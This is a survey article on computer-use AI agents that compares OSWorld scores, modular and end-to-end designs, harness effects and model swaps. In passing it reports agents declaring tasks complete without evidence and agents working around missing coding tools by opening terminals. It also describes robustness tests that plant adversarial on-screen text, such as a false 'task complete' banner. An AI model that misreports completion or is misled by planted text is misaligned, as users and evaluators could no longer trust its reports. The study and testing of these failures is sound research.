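OSWorld scores have risen a lot since UI-TARS. On the verified version of the benchmark, Yutori lists the original 72-billion-parameter UI-TARS at 25.8% with 50 steps and UI-TARS-2 at 53.1% with 100 steps. H Company's Holo3 scores highest among the specialised models in the August 2026 table, at 80.4%.

General models in a thin loop score higher still. Claude Fable 5 led them in August, and by October Steel.dev, a site that tracks published scores, listed Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max at 86.1%. The top score in Yutori's full table, 90.2%, belongs to Intelligence-Indeed Agent, a framework built around a model. An agent with external logic therefore leads the benchmark, even though such logic is said to hold agents back. Part of its lead may come from its ability to run code, because the specialised and thin-loop entries had no separate channel for code.

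Differences between harnesses make the ranking less informative about design. Claude Sonnet 4.6 has at least three scores on the verified benchmark: 72.1% as a general model in Yutori's table, 78.5% in Steel.dev's listing, with a harness that Anthropic had revised, and 81.5% inside Pointer Agent, a framework that can run code. *StateAct* reports a larger effect from a harness that gives priority to the state of programs over screenshots, which raised a 31-billion-parameter computer-use model from 66.9% to 81.1%. These gaps are as large as many of those between designs.

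The known leaders on *OSWorld 2.0*, the successor to OSWorld with much longer tasks, are general models. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 ranks first among the results Steel.dev tracks, fully completing 32.0% of tasks. Snorkel AI reports a higher figure, 44.33%, for Claude Opus 5, but the two may not be comparable because published results differ in benchmark release, step limit and grader.

### High scores on screens that stay the same

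A high OSWorld score shows that an agent can do many kinds of office work in a particular set of programs. Inferring that it would also work after a redesign means assuming that it succeeds by understanding the screen rather than remembering it. Two agents could each complete 80% of the tasks, even if one finds the Save button by its label and icon and the other has learned roughly where LibreOffice puts it. Every run starts from the same saved machine state, so their scores would differ only if the button were moved.

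The assumption is plausible. Memorising positions becomes harder as the number of programs and tasks grows, and an agent that completes more than 80% of 361 varied tasks has probably learned something general about menus and dialogs. But the tasks use a small set of programs, and developers can train on those same programs. AndroidWorld randomises the details of its tasks, which makes memorised answers less useful, but an agent can still rely on memorised layouts.

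Some of the score depends little on reading a screen, because commands can replace much of the clicking in nearly half of the tasks. In one task that Epoch AI describes, the agent has to fill each blank spreadsheet cell with the value above it. A person would do this in LibreOffice, but an agent can write a few lines of Python, and the checker accepts the result.

Excluding agents with a coding tool doesn't completely solve this. Epoch AI observed models without such a tool installing Python packages. An agent that can click and type can also open a terminal. To use OSWorld to test how an agent handles a changed interface, a researcher would need to inspect the agent's runs and set aside the tasks it completed with commands.

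Other parts of the score depend on how the agent interprets the instructions. Epoch AI judged about 10% of the tasks to be seriously flawed and many others to be ambiguous. In one ambiguous task, the agent has to "align" text boxes on three slides, and the reviewers disagreed about whether that meant moving the boxes or the text inside them. An agent that guesses the intended meaning more often will score higher, even if it is no better at finding a moved button.

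The newer benchmark, *OSWorld 2.0*, is more demanding but does not fill this gap. It changes some tasks midway, but it uses its own copies of 31 web services, partly to prevent the layout changes that affect live sites. Claude Opus 4.8, the best agent in the paper, scored 83.5% on the older benchmark but only 20.6% on *OSWorld 2.0*. The paper attributes the failures mainly to agents losing track of constraints, missing new information or skipping checks, rather than to trouble with clicking and typing. The drop in score therefore mostly reflects longer and more complicated work on sites with stable layouts.

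## Why some developers keep separate modules

Developers who still build modular agents have mostly replaced long chains of detectors and captioning models with a few large parts that pass each other instructions in plain English in their recent systems. They argue that keeping the parts separate lets them replace one without retraining the rest, use a specialized model for each job, find the part that caused a failure, and have one model check another's work. The best-documented examples are Agent S2 and its successor Agent S3, from the company Simular, and GTA1, from Salesforce and two universities.

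### How Agent S2 divides the work

In *Agent S2*, Agashe, Wong and colleagues (2025) argue that planning, acting and grounding need different strengths, which a single model may not combine well. Training a model for one skill often weakens its others, and examples that teach both reasoning and grounding are expensive to collect. They conclude that several models together can beat the best single model, even if each is slightly worse than the best model available for its task.

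In Agent S2, a general model called the Manager first splits a task into subgoals. For the dentist appointment, these might be to open the calendar, fill in the form and save the event. Another general model, the Worker, takes the first subgoal and chooses one action at a time. It describes the target of each action in words and sends the action to one of three grounding specialists:

- The visual specialist receives a screenshot and a description, such as "the New Event button", and returns a point to click.
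- The textual specialist selects passages of text. The Worker supplies the first and last words of the passage, and OCR finds where they are on the screen.
- The structural specialist fills in spreadsheets. The Worker lists cells and values, and a program writes them directly, so it doesn't matter how wide the columns are or where the table starts.

The Worker can switch specialists when one fails. In one run, it tried to select a paragraph with the visual specialist, detected the error and switched to the textual specialist.

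When the Worker finishes a subgoal or gives up on it, the Manager rewrites the remaining subgoals based on the new screen. Many earlier planners revised a plan only after a failure. In one task, the agent had to turn off "Dim screen when inactive", but no setting had exactly that name. The agent replanned and found the right one. It would have to do the same if an update renamed a setting.

Agashe and colleagues tested both ideas on 65 OSWorld tasks with a limit of 50 steps. The mixture of specialists raised the success rate from 33.85% to 38.46%, and replanning after every subgoal added 6.15 percentage points compared with replanning only after failures. These gains amount to three and four tasks respectively, so they could be due to chance.

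### Replacing one part

GTA1 has a simpler structure. Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *GTA1*, pair OpenAI's reasoning model o3, which decides what to do, with a grounder that they trained to find the target. Developers usually train grounders to predict the centre of a button, which penalises clicks that are off centre but would still work. For GTA1, they used reinforcement learning instead. The grounder makes several guesses for the same instruction, and each guess earns a reward r of 1 if it lands inside the target's box and 0 if it doesn't. Training then compares each guess with the others:

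A = (r − mean of the rewards) / standard deviation of the rewards.

If two of eight guesses hit the button, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each hit gets a value of about 1.73 and each miss about −0.58, so training makes the hits more likely and the misses less likely. If all eight hit or all eight miss, there is nothing to compare, so the model learns nothing from that example. The resulting 7-billion-parameter grounder scored 50.1% on ScreenSpot-Pro, a test with small targets in professional software. UGround-72B, about ten times as large, scored 34.5%.

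The grounder needs only a screenshot and a sentence, so it can work with any planner that writes clear sentences. Yang and colleagues report four combinations on the verified version of OSWorld:

| | o3 as planner | GPT-5 as planner |
|---|---|---|
| 7B grounder | 53.1% | 61.0% |
| 32B grounder | 55.4% | 63.4% |

The newer planner, GPT-5, added about eight points with either grounder, and the larger grounder added about two with either planner. The grounder didn't need retraining to work with GPT-5, whereas developers of an end-to-end agent would have to train a new model on GUI data to get the same benefit. But a compatible upgrade doesn't always improve the score. On WindowsAgentArena, a set of 154 Windows tasks, switching to GPT-5 raised the score by 1.3 points with the smaller grounder and lowered it by 0.6 with the larger one.

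Agent S2 can also use different visual grounding models. When Agashe and colleagues varied this model, two with 7 billion parameters did better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a large general model.

### Tracing a fault

The sentences that pass between modules also help developers investigate failures. Suppose the agent clicks the calendar's search box instead of "New Event". The grounder made the mistake if the Worker's instruction named the New Event button, and the Worker made it if the instruction named the search box. Agashe and colleagues sorted Agent S2's failures this way and found that bad plans were the most common cause. Earlier papers had mainly blamed grounding, but this result showed that a better grounder was no longer the most urgent improvement. Even Zhang and colleagues, who favour end-to-end training, write that developers use explicit modules to make agents easier to control and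 interpret.

Developers can partly inspect end-to-end agents. UI-TARS, for example, writes a thought before each action, and a developer can compare the thought with the click. Modular and end-to-end agents differ more in how they are repaired. A developer can replace a modular agent's faulty grounder without changing the planner, but correcting an end-to-end model takes further training, which may change its other skills.

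### A second model as checker

Before each action, GTA1's planner proposes several options, typically eight, and a judge picks the one that best fits the task and the screen. Checking first is useful because an agent can't undo some actions, such as sending an email. The judge can be the same model as the planner, so the check isn't necessarily independent. On the original OSWorld, with a limit of 100 steps, choosing among eight proposals raised GTA1's score from 43.4% to 45.2%.

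The method doesn't require a modular agent. Yang and colleagues also applied it to UI-TARS-1.5-7B, an end-to-end agent. With 32 proposals per step, the agent did better in 15 steps than it had in 100 steps without a judge.

Agent S3 checks whole attempts at a task. In *Scaling Agents for Computer Use* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Tu and colleagues, 2025), the agent runs several times on the same task, starting each attempt from an identical virtual machine. A model then compares the screenshots before and after every action and writes down what changed. For clicks, the model also receives a marker at the point of the click and an enlarged view of the area around it, because the agent may continue as if it had pressed Save when it missed the button. A judge model compares the accounts of all the attempts and selects the attempt to use as the result.

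Having a judge compare ten attempts by GPT-5 and choose one raised the OSWorld score from 62.6% to 69.9%. With five attempts by GPT-5 and five by Claude Opus 4.5, the score was 72.6%. When GPT-5 Mini made the attempts, they averaged 49.8%. The judge's choices among them scored 60.2%, while a judge that rated each attempt separately reached only 50.4%.

The published figures also show how much a checker of this kind can do. On 159 of the 361 tasks, or 44%, GPT-5's ten attempts included both successes and failures. The judge picked a success on 78.4% of these tasks according to the benchmark's scripts, and on 92.8% according to people who reviewed its choices. Using the scripts' figure, the rest of the score can be worked out:

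69.9 − (0.44 × 78.4) ≈ 35.

All ten attempts therefore succeeded on about 35% of the tasks, and none succeeded on about 21%. On the mixed tasks, where some attempts succeeded and others failed, choosing an attempt at random would have found a success about 62% of the time, and the judge raised this to 78%. Like a retry, a judge can help if a slow page spoils three attempts out of ten, but not if a redesigned calendar makes all ten fail.

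Repeated attempts are also expensive and sometimes impractical. Each GPT-5 attempt cost $0.72 on average, so ten cost about $7.20, not including the cost of judging them. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues acknowledge that attempts can interfere with one another when they share an email account, cloud storage or a shopping cart. For example, ten successful attempts to add a dentist appointment to an online calendar could add it ten times.

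### GTA1 against UI-TARS

The strongest published comparison in favour of separate modules is between GTA1-7B with o3, which scores 45.2% on OSWorld, and UI-TARS-1.5-7B alone, which scores 27.4%. The pairing seems well matched because GTA1's grounder is UI-TARS-1.5-7B with further training. *GUI-Perturbed* (Wang, Sikka and colleagues, 2026) lists the two scores together, but its own tests measure grounding on altered web pages, where zooming out made GTA1's grounder less accurate.

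However, the two scores come from different versions of the benchmark. Yang and colleagues report both agents' results on each version. The lead is 18.3 points on the original (45.2% against 26.9%) and 25.7 points on the verified version (53.1% against 27.4%).

A larger problem is that the agents differ in more than their design. o3 is a far stronger reasoner than a model with 7 billion parameters, and GTA1 uses extra computation to propose and judge actions. That computation explains little of the gap, since GTA1 scored 43.4% on the original benchmark without it. This leaves 16.5 points to be explained by o3, the grounder's further training and the harness. Yutori also lists GTA1 as able to run code, which UI-TARS-1.5-7B could not do.

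Results for Jedi-7B, another grounder, suggest that most of the lead comes from o3. On Yutori's leaderboard, Jedi-7B scored 51.0% with o3 as its planner and 29.3% with GPT-4o. Both runs had a limit of 100 steps and no separate channel for code. With GPT-4o, Jedi-7B was barely ahead of UI-TARS-1.5-7B.

o3 did not do well alone either. It completed 23.0% of the verified tasks, less than half of GTA1's 53.1%, presumably because it was poor at finding targets on a screen. Pairing it with a grounder made its reasoning usable. OpenAI took another route and trained a version of o3 for computer use, and this agent scored 42.9% on the original benchmark with up to 200 steps. GTA1 scored 43.4% with half as many steps and no extra proposals. When both agents had a reasoner of this strength, the modular one was about level with the native one, so the comparison with UI-TARS mainly shows the value of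 a better reasoner. None of these tests changed the interface, so they don't show which design is more robust.

### Can a stronger model absorb the gains?

Supporters of end-to-end agents can reply that modules make up for weaknesses the next generation of models won't have. A grounder helped o3 because o3 couldn't click accurately. Once a single model can both plan and click, a separate planner or grounder may add only delay and another source of errors.

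Agent S3 provides some of the best evidence for this reply. Removing the Manager from Agent S2, with GPT-5 as the backbone, raised the score from 48.8% to 57.9% and halved the average time per task. According to the Agent S3 paper, current models can keep track of short plans themselves, which makes a separate planner "unnecessary and sometimes counterproductive", for instance when its subgoals are out of date. The Manager had been a central part of Agent S2 only six months earlier. Agent S3 keeps a separate coding agent, which accounts for most of the later rise to 62.6%.

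A fairer test of the reply compares the same backbone model with and without a framework. In the table below, the Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores come from Agashe and colleagues and use the original OSWorld with 50 steps. The other scores are for the verified version and come from Yutori, except the score for Claude Opus 4.5 without a framework, which Anthropic reported and Steel.dev lists.

| Backbone | Alone | In a framework | Difference in points |
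|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 26.0% | 34.5% (Agent S2) | +8.5 |
| o3 | 23.0% | 56.0% (Agent S2.5) | +33.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 66.3% | 66.0% (Agent S3, one attempt) | −0.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 66.3% | 67.1% (UiPath Screen Agent) | +0.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 66.3% | 76.3% (VLAA-GUI) | +10.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.1% | 81.5% (Pointer Agent) | +9.4 |

Two of the three frameworks built around Opus 4.5 added almost nothing to its score, consistent with the reply, but VLAA-GUI added ten points. VLAA-GUI and Pointer Agent can both run code, which may explain part of their gains but can't explain all of them, because Agent S3 can run code too. Pointer Agent scores only three points higher than Sonnet 4.6 running in Anthropic's revised harness.

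*StructAgent* (2026) offers a better-controlled comparison, with the same step limit and scoring for every agent. Agent S3 raised the score of Qwen3.5-9B from 27.0% to 40.8% and that of Qwen3.5-27B from 31.6% to 60.2%. The larger model gained about twice as much, contrary to the reply's prediction that it would gain less. One possible explanation is that models of intermediate strength benefit most, because weak models can't make good use of a framework and very strong ones don't need it. The results for o3 and for Agent S3 with Opus 4.5 fit that pattern, but the result for VLAA-GUI doesn't.

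Research on other kinds of agents is also divided. For coding agents, *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) reports that scores ranged from 33.6% to 53.6% depending on the harness with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but only from 73.2% to 77.6% with Claude Opus 4 and 4.5. This fits the reply that more capable models depend less on their harness, though the second range covers fewer harnesses. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) predicted the same pattern in advance and tested it directly on a benchmark for general assistants. Instead, the most capable Anthropic model gained the most from structured harnesses on the harder questions, and the choice of harness changed its score by up to 28 points. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026), another study of coding agents, found that a harness that helps one model may not help another.

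The latest results compare finished products, so they don't isolate what a framework adds. Intelligence-Indeed Agent leads Claude Fable 5 by 4.2 points on the verified benchmark, but Yutori's table doesn't give the framework's backbone. On OSWorld 2.1, an update of the benchmark with longer tasks, Simular's *Sai tops OSWorld 2.1, beating GPT and Opus with lower costs* (2026) reports a partial-credit score of 77.3% for the company's newer agent, Sai, and 77.67% for Claude Opus 5. The evidence so far supports the reply for some modules, such as Agent S2's Manager, but not for frameworks in general.

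### Trained grounding and fewer rules

Developers of modular and end-to-end agents now handle grounding in much the same way. The visual specialist in Simular's modular Agent S2 is UI-TARS-72B, an end-to-end agent used only to find targets. On the end-to-end side, Zhang and colleagues trained OmegaUse's grounding model separately so that learning to click precisely would not interfere with learning to plan. They rewarded it when its predicted point fell inside the target's box, much as GTA1's developers did.

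Both teams also had to clean their training data, because the boxes recorded from web pages and accessibility trees often didn't match what was on the screen. Zhang and colleagues found substantial errors in nearly 40% of their raw examples and corrected many by hand. Yang and colleagues discarded examples whose recorded box didn't sufficiently overlap any element OmniParser found.

Both sides also expect hand-written rules to become outdated. Qin and colleagues make this a main argument for end-to-end training, and Simular has acted on the same concern while keeping a modular design. Agent S2 dropped the accessibility tree that the original Agent S relied on, and Agent S3 dropped the fixed division between Manager and Worker. Agent S2 kept some hand-written code in its structural specialist, which fills in cells through LibreOffice's programming interface. A redesigned toolbar wouldn't affect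 that code, but a spreadsheet program without the same programming interface would require different code.

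## What happens when the underlying model is replaced

When GPT-5 replaced o3 in GTA1 without retraining, the OSWorld score rose by about eight points, but GPT-5 is also the stronger model. Developers may also replace a model because its provider retires it, or because a company wants a smaller one that runs on its own machines, so that screenshots and passwords stay there. If the score then falls, the new model may be weaker, which would hurt an agent of any design, or the prompts, tools and parsing code written for the old model may not suit the new one. Only the second problem counts against the claim that modules are replaceable, and most published swaps don't separate it from a difference in model strength.

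### A small model in four existing frameworks

*LocalLSTC* (Li, Paik and Sui, 2026) replaced GPT-5 with Qwen3.5-9B, an open model small enough for one workstation, in four frameworks with published GPT-5 results. The frameworks were Agent S3; GTA1; CoAct-1, which combines clicking with code; and HiSA, an earlier system by the same researchers that condenses the record of past steps. Each kept its own prompts, grounder, tools, search procedure and limit of 100 steps. Mean success on OSWorld fell from 60.9% to 35.2%, a relative drop of 42%, and every framework lost between 23.0 and 29.6 percentage points.

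After the swap, all four frameworks still ran, but they completed only about a third of the tasks. They probably still helped the small model, because it completed 27.0% of the tasks without a framework in the *StructAgent* tests.

Some of the drop may come from how the scores were compared. Li and colleagues ran Qwen3.5-9B themselves but took the GPT-5 figures from the OSWorld leaderboard, so machines, dates and settings may differ. They also included the eight Google Drive tasks that many evaluations leave out. Even if the GPT-5 runs had skipped them and would have failed them all, this would explain only 1.3 of the 25.7 points.

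To find out how the small model failed, the researchers had another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, label each run for five "control failures": losing track of the current stage, misjudging whether an action worked, repeating a useless action, recovering badly from a problem, and stopping without enough evidence that the task was complete. At least one occurred in 94.7% of the failed runs, and stopping without enough evidence occurred in 78.6%. In the calendar example, the agent might declare the dentist appointment saved while the form is still open.

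These percentages have three limitations. An agent that wrongly declares success will usually get the label for stopping too soon, whatever its original mistake was. Two researchers checked 185 runs by hand and found no control failure in about a quarter of the runs that GPT-5.6 Sol had flagged. The labels also cover only runs with Qwen3.5-9B, so they don't show what the swap changed. GPT-5 might make the same kinds of mistake in the tasks it fails.

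### A control design made for small models

Li and colleagues think the older frameworks ask too much of a small model. Before every action, it has to work out from a growing log which stage it has reached, what it has achieved and what went wrong. Their own framework, LocalLSTC, keeps this information in a separate record:

C_t = (g_t, E_t, f_t).

At step t, g_t is the current subgoal with its unmet requirements, E_t is the evidence from earlier steps, and f_t is feedback about errors or lack of progress. For the calendar, g_t might be "fill in the event form", E_t might be that the form has a title but no time, and f_t might be a warning that the last click changed nothing.

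The planner receives this record with the current screenshot and writes the next actions. Afterwards, the same model summarises what happened, and ordinary code updates the record. If three steps in a row change nothing under the same subgoal, the code adds a warning. When the agent declares the task finished, the model checks the evidence in response to a separate prompt, and the agent continues working if the check fails.

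With Qwen3.5-9B, LocalLSTC completed 47.6% of the OSWorld tasks, averaged over two runs. This is 12.4 points more than the mean of the older frameworks, or

12.4 / 25.7 ≈ 48%

of what they lost in the swap. About half the loss was therefore recoverable by redesigning the framework around the same small model.

However, the redesign changed more than the record. LocalLSTC also has its own set of tools, including Bash commands and calls to programs' software interfaces, and written guidance for each application. No published ablation removes the tools, but one suggests that they were not enough on their own, because a version with the same tools but without the planning half of the design scored 36.4%, about the same as the older frameworks. Removing the feedback half instead gave 41.5%. Smaller effects, such as the 2.5 points lost without loop detection, could be chance, because each of these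 versions ran only once, and two runs of the full design with a 50-step limit had a standard deviation of 3.4 points.

The more serious gap is that Li and colleagues report no result for LocalLSTC with GPT-5. If x stands for that missing score, the comparison looks like this:

| | GPT-5 | Qwen3.5-9B | Absolute drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four older frameworks (mean) | 60.9% | 35.2% | 25.7 points |
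| LocalLSTC | x | 47.6% | x − 47.6 points |

If GPT-5 also scored about 61% in LocalLSTC, the new design would have halved the drop. If it scored 73.3%, the drop would be as large as before, and LocalLSTC would just be a better framework for both models. Measured as a share of GPT-5's score, the drop would be as large as before at 82.4%. A score above 73.3% is quite possible, because Qwen3.8-27B, which is presumably much smaller than GPT-5, reached 73.7% in LocalLSTC. The redesign clearly suits Qwen3.5-9B better, but nobody has shown that it makes an agent less sensitive to a change of model.

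### Stronger models in the same framework

LocalLSTC's score rose with each model upgrade. With a limit of 50 steps, it scored 44.5% with Qwen3.5-9B, 62.7% with Qwen3.6-27B and 72.3% with Qwen3.8-27B. The last two models are the same size, so a newer model generation added almost ten points without any retraining for GUI use, as advocates of modular design promise. But all three models belong to one family and probably follow instructions and format replies in similar ways, which makes them easy to swap.

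A framework can also matter less as the model improves. Xie, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *AgentSynth*, generated desktop tasks by chaining simple subtasks, from one at the easiest level to six at the hardest. They tested models alone and inside Agent S3. The weaker models, o4-mini and GPT-4.1, gained substantially from the framework. Their success roughly doubled at the easiest level, where o4-mini alone had completed 18% of tasks. GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 reached the highest scores with the framework, which the researchers take as evidence that model quality and framework both contribute. In *StructAgent*, however, Agent S3 helped the stronger of two Qwen models more, so neither pattern looks like a general rule.

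The value of an upgrade also depended on task length in *AgentSynth*. Replacing GPT-4.1 with GPT-5.1 inside Agent S3 raised success from 36% to 62% on tasks with one subtask, but only from 10% to 14% on the longest tasks, a gain of two tasks out of 50. The framework didn't compensate for the stronger model's difficulty with long tasks.

In Scratch, a programming language for children, Agent S2 lowered the scores of two of the three models. Users build Scratch programs by dragging blocks until they snap together, which demands more precision than clicking a button. Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *See, Plan, Snap*, gave agents 83 tasks, such as repairing a game or writing a small calculator:

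| | Alone | In Agent S2 | Change in tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 13.25% | 6.02% | −6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8.43% | 7.23% | −1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.02% | 7.23% | +1 |

Replacing Gemini 2.5 Pro with GPT-5 gained six tasks when the models were used on their own but lost one inside Agent S2. Zhang, Ye and colleagues attribute this to Agent S2's use of a smaller model to locate elements on the screen. This helps a backbone with weak visual localisation, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, but holds back one that can locate elements better by itself.

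Their test of single drags fits this explanation. GPT-5 completed 23% of the drags at the first attempt, while UI-TARS-1.5-7B, which is about the size of many grounders, completed under 2%. But in the table, only GPT-5's result changed by more than one task. Gemini completed one more task inside Agent S2, but its partial score, the average share of checks passed per task, fell slightly. The drop for GPT-5 is decent evidence of a poor fit, but there is very little evidence that Agent S2 helps Gemini.

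The same study tested AWM, a framework that saves workflows from successful tasks for later use. With dragging, AWM raised the number of tasks Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed from 7 to 12, the best result of any agent. When Claude could add and connect blocks through text commands, AWM lowered the number from 65 to 53. So whether a framework helps a model can depend on which actions the model can use. The researchers argue that AWM had too few successful drags to learn from. That might explain why it lowered the scores of GPT-5 and Gemini with dragging, but not why it helped Claude.

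### An analogy from coding agents

Researchers have compared harnesses more often for coding agents, which edit files and run commands, than for GUI agents. Coding agents don't have to find buttons on a screen, so the results don't measure grounding, but they are relevant to prompts and the format of tool calls.

*RoadmapBench* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can implement the new features of real software releases. It ran 11 models in two harnesses, OpenHands and Terminus 2, on 115 tasks. For six of the models, the table gives the share of tasks each agent fully completed.

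| | OpenHands | Terminus 2 | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 39.1% | 38.3% | −0.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 32.2% | 31.3% | −0.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 18.3% | 10.4% | −7.9 |
| GLM-5.1 | 18.3% | 20.9% | +2.6 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 12.2% | 16.5% | +4.3 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 10.4% | 4.3% | −6.1 |

The two strongest models' scores differed by one task each between the two harnesses. Xu and colleagues report swings of 3 to 10 points among the weaker models, but their results show a range of 0.8 to 7.9. They attribute the swings to the format of tool calls. OpenHands defines each tool with named arguments, which makes a correct call easier to write. Terminus 2 requires a batch of commands in one structured reply, which GLM-5.1 and Qwen3.6-Plus apparently handle better. GLM-5.1 ties with DeepSeek-V4-Pro in one harness and completes twice as many tasks in the other. Each model had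 only one trial, so the smaller differences may be noise.

Results on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, suggest that even strong models don't work equally well in every harness. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* compares 20 models that each appeared in at least three harnesses, and the median gap between a model's best and worst score was 13.6 points. Claude Opus 4.6, whose score barely changed between harnesses in RoadmapBench, ranged from 58.0% to 76.4%. A model doesn't necessarily do well in its own developer's harness. Claude Opus 4.6 got its lowest score in Anthropic's Claude Code, and Gemini 3.1 Pro also did worst in its developer's harness, while GPT-5 did best in OpenAI's.

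These entries come from different teams with different prompts and software versions, and the gap between best and worst tends to grow with the number of harnesses. The gap therefore overstates the performance loss from a typical swap. But RoadmapBench tested only two harnesses, and both may suit Claude. On WebArena, where agents use copies of real websites in a setting closer to GUI work, GPT-4o's scores ranged from 19.2% to 54.6% across harnesses.

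### What end-to-end agents depend on

When developers replace the model in an end-to-end agent, they keep only the harness, which has to match the new model's action format, coordinates, screenshot size and tool version. The most detailed documentation of these requirements covers general models in a thin loop, but harnesses for end-to-end agents have to meet the same kinds of requirements.

Even models for the same purpose use different action formats. Anthropic's *Computer use tool* documents 17 named actions, such as `left_click` and `zoom`, and Claude often requests several in one reply. The harness has to carry them out in order, stop at the first failure and return a result for every one, including those it skipped. A harness that reads only the first action will fail at the next request, because the service rejects a conversation in which any action lacks a result. For GPT-6 Astra,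 OpenAI instead recommends having the model write code that moves the mouse and takes screenshots. A harness made for single clicks would need a safe place to run that code, or it could use OpenAI's structured computer tool, which still works with the model.

Models also express coordinates differently, which is a less obvious problem. UI-TARS gives positions as fractions of the screen, so a harness that expects pixels would always click in the top left corner. OpenAI's computer tool returns pixels of the screenshot it receives. Anthropic's *Computer use* documents the 2025 version of Claude's tool, in which the harness declares a display size in the request, for instance 1024 by 768. Any of these conventions works if the harness converts the numbers correctly.

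The right screenshot size also depends on the model. OpenAI's *Computer use* advises developers to send screenshots at their original resolution, up to 10.24 million pixels, because this makes clicks more accurate. The limit for the Claude 4.6 models is about 1.15 million pixels, with no side longer than 1,568 pixels, while a 1920 × 1080 screen has about 2.07 million. Anthropic's *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude* warns that the service shrinks larger images before the model receives them, which degrades them and leaves them mismatched with the harness's copies. It therefore recommends shrinking screenshots before sending them, and calls this the most effective single optimisation.

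If the harness shrinks a screenshot, it has to scale the click coordinates back up. Suppose it reduces a 1920 × 1080 screen to 1280 × 720, and the Save button is at (1500, 900) on the real screen. The model finds the button at (1000, 600) in the smaller image. If the harness clicks there without multiplying by 1.5, it misses by 500 pixels horizontally and 300 vertically. Orgo's *OpenAI computer use*, a guide from a company that hosts virtual computers for agents, notes that such clicks raise no error. A developer who swaps models and sees the score collapse might easily blame the new model.

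An outdated tool version, by contrast, is easy to notice. Claude Opus 4.7 works only with an older version of the computer tool. On Anthropic's own service, Claude Opus 5.5 works only with the August 2026 version and returns an error for the older one, so a developer who upgrades from Opus 4.7 must also change the harness. On Amazon's Bedrock service, Opus 5.5 still accepts the older version, so the same upgrade can work without that change.

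Pipelines that use these models have the same requirements, plus their own prompts and connections between modules. An end-to-end agent has fewer places where a swap can go wrong, but one wrong scaling factor can make almost every click miss.

Documentation shows what can break but not how often it does, and direct measurements for end-to-end agents are scarce. The Scratch study offers some indirect evidence. In one version of its single-drag test, the researchers told each model exactly where to start the drag. GPT-5 and Qwen3-VL-32B, both general models, started at the right component in at least 99% of attempts, but UI-TARS-1.5-7B did so in only 57%, up from 49% without the help. UI-TARS may have learned to take positions from the image and ignore coordinates in the text, it may use a different coordinate convention from the test's, or it may just be a small model that follows instructions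 poorly. The experiment wasn't designed to distinguish between these explanations.

### How to separate strength from fit

Testing every model in every harness would separate the two. Let S(m, h) be the success rate of model m in harness h. It can be divided into

S(m, h) = μ + α_m + β_h + γ_mh + noise,

where μ is the overall average, α_m is the strength of the model across all harnesses, and β_h is the quality of the harness across all models. The remaining term, γ_mh, is the fit: how much better or worse this pair does than the model and harness would lead one to expect. Changing only the model mixes α and γ, which is the problem with the fall from 60.9% to 35.2%.

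With two models, A and B, and two harnesses, 1 and 2, the difference in fit is

I = [S(A, 1) − S(B, 1)] − [S(A, 2) − S(B, 2)].

If one model is simply stronger, its lead is the same in both harnesses and I is zero. In RoadmapBench, with DeepSeek-V4-Pro as A and GLM-5.1 as B,

I = (18.3 − 18.3) − (10.4 − 20.9) = 10.5 points.

Neither the strength of the models nor the quality of the harnesses can account for this under the formula, which leaves fit and chance.

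The obvious first experiment for GUI agents is to run GPT-5 in LocalLSTC and rerun it in the four older frameworks on the same machines. A full pass through OSWorld would cost less than $270 at the $0.72 per attempt that Agent S3 cost with GPT-5. Each combination would need several runs, because I combines the noise of four scores. If each score varies by 1.5 points between runs, as Agent S3's did, I has a standard deviation of 3 points with one run per combination and about 1 point with ten. The Qwen runs seem to vary more, so they would need more repetitions.

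The comparison should also include models of similar strength from different families. GPT-5 and Qwen3.5-9B differ so much in ability that a framework might suit one better only because the other can't follow its longer prompts. That difference in fit would be real, but we could learn little from it about the usual case, in which a developer replaces one capable model with another.

A further experiment would measure how much of the performance lost in a model swap can be recovered. After each swap, a developer would have a fixed number of hours to adapt the prompts, action format and image scaling on one set of tasks, without changing the tools or search procedure. The agent would then run on tasks the developer had not used. Any performance recovered by the adaptation had been lost because the new model did not fit the original setup. The remaining loss could come from a weakness of the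 new model or from a mismatch the developer failed to fix, and testing the model in other harnesses would help to distinguish the two.

The same experiment can include end-to-end agents. Each would run in its own harness, in another agent's harness without changes, and in that second harness with a small translator for action names, coordinates and screenshot sizes. If the translator restores most of the score, the agent can move between harnesses with little adaptation. If it doesn't, the model probably depends on conventions from its training that are harder to translate, such as how many past screenshots it receives or when it writes out its reasoning.

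## What happens when an app's appearance or content changes

An agent can also stop working because the app has changed, even if its model and harness stay the same. A high benchmark score doesn't show whether an agent reads the screen or remembers it, so a proper test needs the same task in several versions of one app.

In 2024, Xie and colleagues moved, resized and cluttered the windows in OSWorld, and *Benchmarking Mobile Device Control Agents across Diverse Configurations* introduced B-MoCA, a set of 131 everyday Android tasks in apps such as Calendar and Instagram. B-MoCA randomises the icon positions, font size, wallpaper, language and type of device. Later experiments have tried to isolate the effect of particular changes.

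### Eight versions of the same apps

*OpenApps* (Ullrich, Su et al., 2025) provides six simple apps: a calendar, a messenger, a to-do list, a map, a shop and a code editor. Each app reads its colours, fonts and content from a text file, so a researcher can change one without changing the others. The fifteen tasks take only a few steps, such as adding "buy milk" to the to-do list or deleting a deadline from the calendar. A run succeeds only if the app's complete final state is correct, so an agent that adds the milk but deletes another item fails.

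The main experiment used the default version of the six apps and seven altered versions. Three versions changed the appearance, using a dark theme, a black-and-white theme, or Brush Script, a font that imitates handwriting. The other four changed the content, using German text, long descriptions, misleading descriptions, or adversarial text such as a banner stating that the task was complete. Each change applied to all six apps at once.

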